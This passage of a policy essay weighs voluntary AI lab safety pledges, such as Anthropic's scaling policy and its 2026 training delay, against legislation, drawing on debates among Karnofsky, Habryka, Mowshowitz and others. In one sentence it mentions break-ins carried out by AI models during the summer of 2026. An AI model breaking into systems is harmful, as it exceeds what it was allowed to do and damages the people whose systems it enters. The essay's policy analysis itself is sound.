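Harris also suggested targeting companies that sell products other than AI. Harris's earlier research on the anti-abortion movement found that boycotting everything a company sells may work better than boycotting one product across all companies. A company like Microsoft might therefore be more vulnerable to a boycott than a lab that sells only AI.

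Having few targets also means each refusal matters. Egg campaigners could leave a grocer that refused for later, but a lab that refuses a costly safeguard can take customers from the ones that accept it. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. A law solves this problem only for the companies it covers. California cannot do much about a Chinese lab that does no business there, so government-first advocates eventually need an international agreement, which is harder to get than a state law.

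### Is there enough time?

Wildeford defends the path from pledge to law but doubts that AI leaves enough time for it. Aviation standards developed over decades and drew on lessons from accidents. He compares AI with dams. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a 1911 dam collapse in the town of Austin killed 78 people, but if a collapse killed everyone on Earth, nobody would be left to pass a law.

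For AI, the first part of the path from voluntary commitments to regulation was fairly quick. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and California required frameworks from the largest developers two years later. The European Union started with legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its powers to enforce the Act on the most capable models began five years later, in August 2026. Going to government first did not save time in this comparison, though it produced a stronger regulator.

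The two years in California are also a poor guide to how long a stricter law would take, because SB 53 required little of the largest labs that they weren't already doing. Advocates would most like the law to make labs stop developing a dangerous model until adequate safeguards are in place, but no lab has shown that it will do this.

### Expertise and vague promises

In *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI*, Wasil (2023), an AI policy researcher, argued that governments should manage risks this large, as they do with nuclear plants and laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. He also objected that the company policies relied on tests that did not exist. Aviation and nuclear power have detailed methods for detecting unsafe planes and plants, but AI researchers had no complete list of dangerous abilities and no reliable tests even for the ones they knew about.

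The second objection has held up fairly well, since Anthropic's own tests left the company unsure for months how much biological risk its models posed. But a government agency that could block unsafe models would have the same trouble deciding which ones to block. Wasil preferred a worldwide ban on AI development above a certain amount of computing power, which officials could enforce without testing what a model can do. Such a ban would also stop some harmless models, and governments would have to lower the limit as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

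A lab's expertise also helps it write promises that are hard to check. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* calls the company policies a nice attempt to commit to specific practices but predicts that they will do more harm than good by default. It recommends starting from established risk management methods instead. The labs know their models best, but people in other industries have more experience deciding how much risk is acceptable and who should make that decision.

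The former Humane League campaigner had seen the same problem with food companies, which happily promised to care about animals but resisted committing to a specific standard. He worried that AI advocates did not yet have a specific standard to ask for. Chicken campaigners had once lacked one too. They wanted companies to use slower-growing birds but did not know which breeds were best, so they asked companies to promise to switch by 2024 to breeds that a certifier would approve once university researchers had finished comparing them. An AI lab could likewise promise to run whatever tests an independent body approves and to publish the results.

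This would let advocates win a firm promise before the details exist, though the promise's value would then depend on the certifier. Karnofsky said in 2026 that Anthropic had trouble finding suitable outside reviewers because many of its employees had friends in the AI safety community and might become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the work. A government body would have fewer such ties, which is a reason to involve government even in a voluntary program.

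### What does a broken promise prove?

Karnofsky found in policy discussions that officials cared enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down. This supports starting with the companies, since a company that already uses a safeguard can show whether it slows work down. But if a company tries a safeguard and gives up, opponents of a law requiring that safeguard can say it was never feasible.

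He considered this risk when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Regulators might conclude that the labs' statements about safety are empty, or that a lab cannot keep the risks low on its own. He put the second conclusion as "We can't leave this up to the companies." He thought both were mostly true and did not want to keep a bad policy to hide them. Still, a lab that wants regulators to draw the second conclusion has to argue for it, and one commenter complained that his most important sentence about regulation was buried in a long post.

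Promises that a company cannot keep may also mislead advocates. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the company would protect its models from government-backed hackers or stop. Habryka thought a company moving as fast as Anthropic could not provide that protection. He had warned people who wanted the United States to beat China to powerful AI that China would steal the models. They replied that Anthropic had promised to prevent it. If Habryka is right, the promise encouraged people to support the race by making it look safer than it was.

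### What does the fallback cost?

The fallback argument appeals to people who expect legislatures to do little. Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", because he fears that burdensome demands with small benefits will turn people against safety work in general. He also saw public reporting restrain Anthropic without a law. When someone proposed loosening a protection against misuse, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next safeguards report.

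Companies face the most competitive pressure to break a pledge when no law restrains their competitors. Wasil predicted this in 2023 with an example. Company A needs two years to learn how to control its system and thinks Company B is only two months behind, so A breaks its promise and continues. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its February 2026 rewrite, according to GovAI. Voluntary pledges are therefore a more reliable fallback for filters and reports than for a pause.

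Labs-first work also uses people who could be doing something else. Habryka estimated that around 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone to plans based on conditional promises. He included work at METR and at Apollo Research, which also tests models for dangerous behavior. Others thought he was exaggerating. One commenter noted that much research on misaligned AI had nothing to do with pledges, and Karnofsky said that interest in testing models came before the frameworks and had other benefits.

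Beth Barnes, who leads METR, argued that the organization had taken few experienced people away from other safety work. She counted only two or three employees who had held full-time technical jobs in AI safety. Another commenter listed 14 with some earlier connection to the field. Barnes accepted that her first wording had been too strong but kept her conclusion. The disagreement was partly about whom to count, since Habryka thought organizers and good communicators were scarcer than technical researchers. A campaign in Congress would need organizers and communicators most.

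Safety advocates can also lose credibility if they defend a company's promise and the company then drops it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recalls an online argument in which a critic said Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, accused the critic of not having read it and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". After Anthropic removed the promise, people who had defended it this way became less persuasive about the next one. Karnofsky also worried about credibility, but thought safety advocates would lose more of it by defending a promise that most people would find unreasonable once they understood it.

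Even with good estimates of these costs, the choice could depend on an effect too small to measure. Suppose AI causes 100 units of expected harm and a strong law would remove 60 of them. Advocates could spend their budget on legislators and make the law four percentage points more likely, which is worth 2.4 units. Or they could spend it on a pledge that removes 6 units but has only an even chance of lasting, which is worth 3 (ignoring the small overlap if both succeed). The pledge is worth more unless it also makes the law one percentage point less likely, which would subtract 0.6 and make the two options equal. Nobody can currently tell whether a pledge changes the chance of a law by one point in either direction.

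### The 2026 reassessment

Karnofsky's post about Anthropic's new policy started a long argument about whether advocates had chosen the wrong strategy. Habryka wrote that in about 2023, some people wanted to tell policymakers that AI progress was already too fast and ask them to slow it down, while others thought policymakers were not ready for this and sought if-then commitments instead. Most of the field's resources went to the second group, he wrote, and its plan had failed: "There are no ifs, there are also no thens." He said that the tests had produced no clear thresholds and that the few companies that had promised anything similar regretted it.

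He wanted people to push instead for rules that would take effect immediately, such as liability for harm, limits on new data centers, taxes on AI chips and mandatory audits. Above all, he wanted them to explain the risk of extinction directly to policymakers. In his experience, almost anyone in government who thought seriously about it concluded that preventing superintelligence was essential.

Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. He thought political support for slowing AI had been much weaker than he had hoped, and that this counted against the frameworks but even more against demands for an immediate pause. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice included much of what the frameworks had introduced, but he saw almost no progress on laws meant to slow AI. Habryka replied that he had never expected a sudden pause in 2023. He had wanted governments to slow development step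 by step, and he thought SB 1047, which relied on liability and needed no capability tests, had come closer to success than any if-then law.

Habryka and Karnofsky both cited European rules in their favor. Habryka cited the AI Act, which he counted as direct regulation because its duties apply whether or not a model has crossed a danger threshold. Karnofsky cited the code that fills in the Act's details. Each has a point, since the labs' frameworks influenced the code much more than the Act. Another commenter cited the code's rule against going ahead with unacceptable risks. That is close to an if-then rule, so Habryka's claim that the if-then idea was dead seems too strong, and so does Karnofsky's claim that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause.

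Some supporters of the frameworks also changed their minds. Hubinger said people should now expect less from them, because their value had depended on their becoming regulation, which he considered extremely unlikely. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, said the company had wrongly predicted the political environment, though he thought the new promises still had some force. Mowshowitz said of Anthropic's attempt to restrain itself, "The experiment is over." He agreed that admitting this was better than pretending the attempt was working.

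### How have those verdicts held up?

| View in early 2026 | What happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Habryka: if-then commitments are dead | OpenAI asked for a law requiring an alignment evaluation before release, but Congress did not pass one |
| Hubinger: frameworks are extremely unlikely to become regulation | New York finalized its framework law and Illinois passed one, but neither requires a pause |
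| Karnofsky: there is little political will to slow AI | Some company leaders called for slower development, and senators discussed a power to block releases |
| Mowshowitz: Anthropic will not pause at a serious cost to itself | Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks |

Hubinger's prediction was too pessimistic if he meant any regulation at all, because SB 53 was already in force when he made it. If he meant a rule that would make a lab stop, no US law had proved him wrong by December.

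The Senate talks in September support Habryka's view that legislators will consider direct controls on AI without a company pledge to copy. But the talks gained momentum after the summer's break-ins by AI models, so they do not show that advocates could have won the same attention in 2023 by asking for it. The testing work may also not have been wasted, since a government that can block unsafe models needs people who can recognize them, and one of the senators' main disagreements was about who should do the testing.

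Karnofsky was right that the laws most likely to pass would resemble what companies already did, but he may have treated political will as more fixed than it is. One commenter had objected that the labs' leaders help create political will and could tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. In September, some leaders called for slower development. A strategy based only on what legislators would have accepted in February would have missed the chance the Senate talks offered.

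### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic's conduct also became harder to classify. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

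The six-week delay probably gained the world very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of its length. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic is continuing, and its competitors have not promised to wait.

In April, Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for long at an important cost. Six weeks seems too short to qualify. The stop on releases might come closer, because it directly affects what Anthropic can sell and has no fixed end date, but in early December it was less than a week old.

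The delay is mildly encouraging for the labs-first strategy. It shows that a leading lab will accept some delay when no law requires it, which Karnofsky's critics had reason to doubt. His argument for flexibility also looks a little better, since Anthropic slowed down nine months after it dropped its promise to do so. But Anthropic chose when to stop and can resume whenever it likes, so other people cannot plan around the delay. A rule that imposed the same six weeks on every leading lab would probably delay dangerous capabilities much more, because no competitor could use the time to catch up.

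The announcement may matter more as an argument than as a delay. Karnofsky had argued that the leader in a race is usually the most credible to propose a draw, and Anthropic was among the leaders when it acted. Advocates could use the delay to ask legislators for a common rule, and they could ask Anthropic to support a specific one by name.

### Can advocates do both?

Most people in this debate want both companies and governments to act, so they could divide the work. Some organizations would negotiate with labs, while others would protest or work with legislators. Harris thinks movements benefit from this variety, partly because radical groups can make moderate ones more appealing. Dividing the work also means that no group has to criticize a lab publicly while trying to keep its trust.

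The groups risk undermining one another. If a respected researcher praises a weak pledge while others are lobbying for a law, a legislator who wants to do nothing can quote the researcher. In 2023, Christiano and Karnofsky reduced this risk by promoting company policies and saying in the same posts that regulation would still be necessary. Groups that negotiate with labs could make such a statement a condition of their public support, and they would give up almost nothing by doing so.

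Advocates could ask a company to pledge its political support for a named law. Anthropic's earlier policy had a weak version of this. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, if the company lowered its safeguards because of a reckless competitor, it would "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation. The current policy requires Anthropic to describe its efforts to encourage regulation if it goes ahead with a high-risk model, but a few speeches might satisfy either promise.

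A stronger pledge would name a bill and the provisions the company will keep supporting if the bill changes. Naming the provisions matters more than naming the bill, because legislators often weaken a bill to win over opponents, as they did when they removed the audit requirement from SB 53. The company could also publish its lobbying positions, which federal reports do not include, and promise not to fund campaigns against the bill's supporters. For example, advocates could have asked OpenAI in September to endorse Senator Warner's bill or list the changes it would need. If OpenAI had refused, they would have learned something about how much it wanted the mandatory rules it had just requested.

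A company might still endorse a strict bill because it expects the bill to fail. Advocates can partly guard against this by asking the company for help when it could affect the outcome, such as testimony before a committee vote, and by giving the company little public credit before then.

Mowshowitz argues that a company whose promise depends on what others do should say so at the start. For example, a lab could promise to stop at a certain danger threshold once the other leading labs have accepted the same rule or a law binds them all. This would be easier to keep than Anthropic's old promise, but it would protect nobody until the condition was met, and every lab could wait for the others to sign. Karnofsky doubts that all the relevant companies would ever agree voluntarily. If he is right, such a promise is useful mainly as a public statement that the lab would accept a law.

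Nobody set a date for the binding rules that were supposed to replace the White House commitments of 2023. A pledge with no date can delay a law for years without anyone openly deciding to wait. It would be better to keep the safeguard in place and limit how long the government will wait before it acts. Giving the pledge an end date is the simplest fix, but the safeguard would disappear if no law were ready by then.

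For instance, five labs might promise to let outside experts test every new model before release. Legislators could agree to review the results after 12 months and introduce a bill if any lab had skipped a test. The conditions would have to be strict enough to reveal a problem early. The European carmakers' 2003 checkpoint was not strict enough, and they met it while falling behind on their final target.

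Legislators can also miss their own deadlines, as the European Commission did with its promised cage ban. It would be more reliable to pass a law now that takes effect automatically if the labs break their promise, as the full Danish carbon tax did for firms that broke theirs. Advocates would need the votes at the start, so this would not help while Congress refuses to act. But some legislators who oppose immediate rules might accept rules that apply only if the companies break their word, and companies that trust their own promises would struggle to justify opposing such a law.
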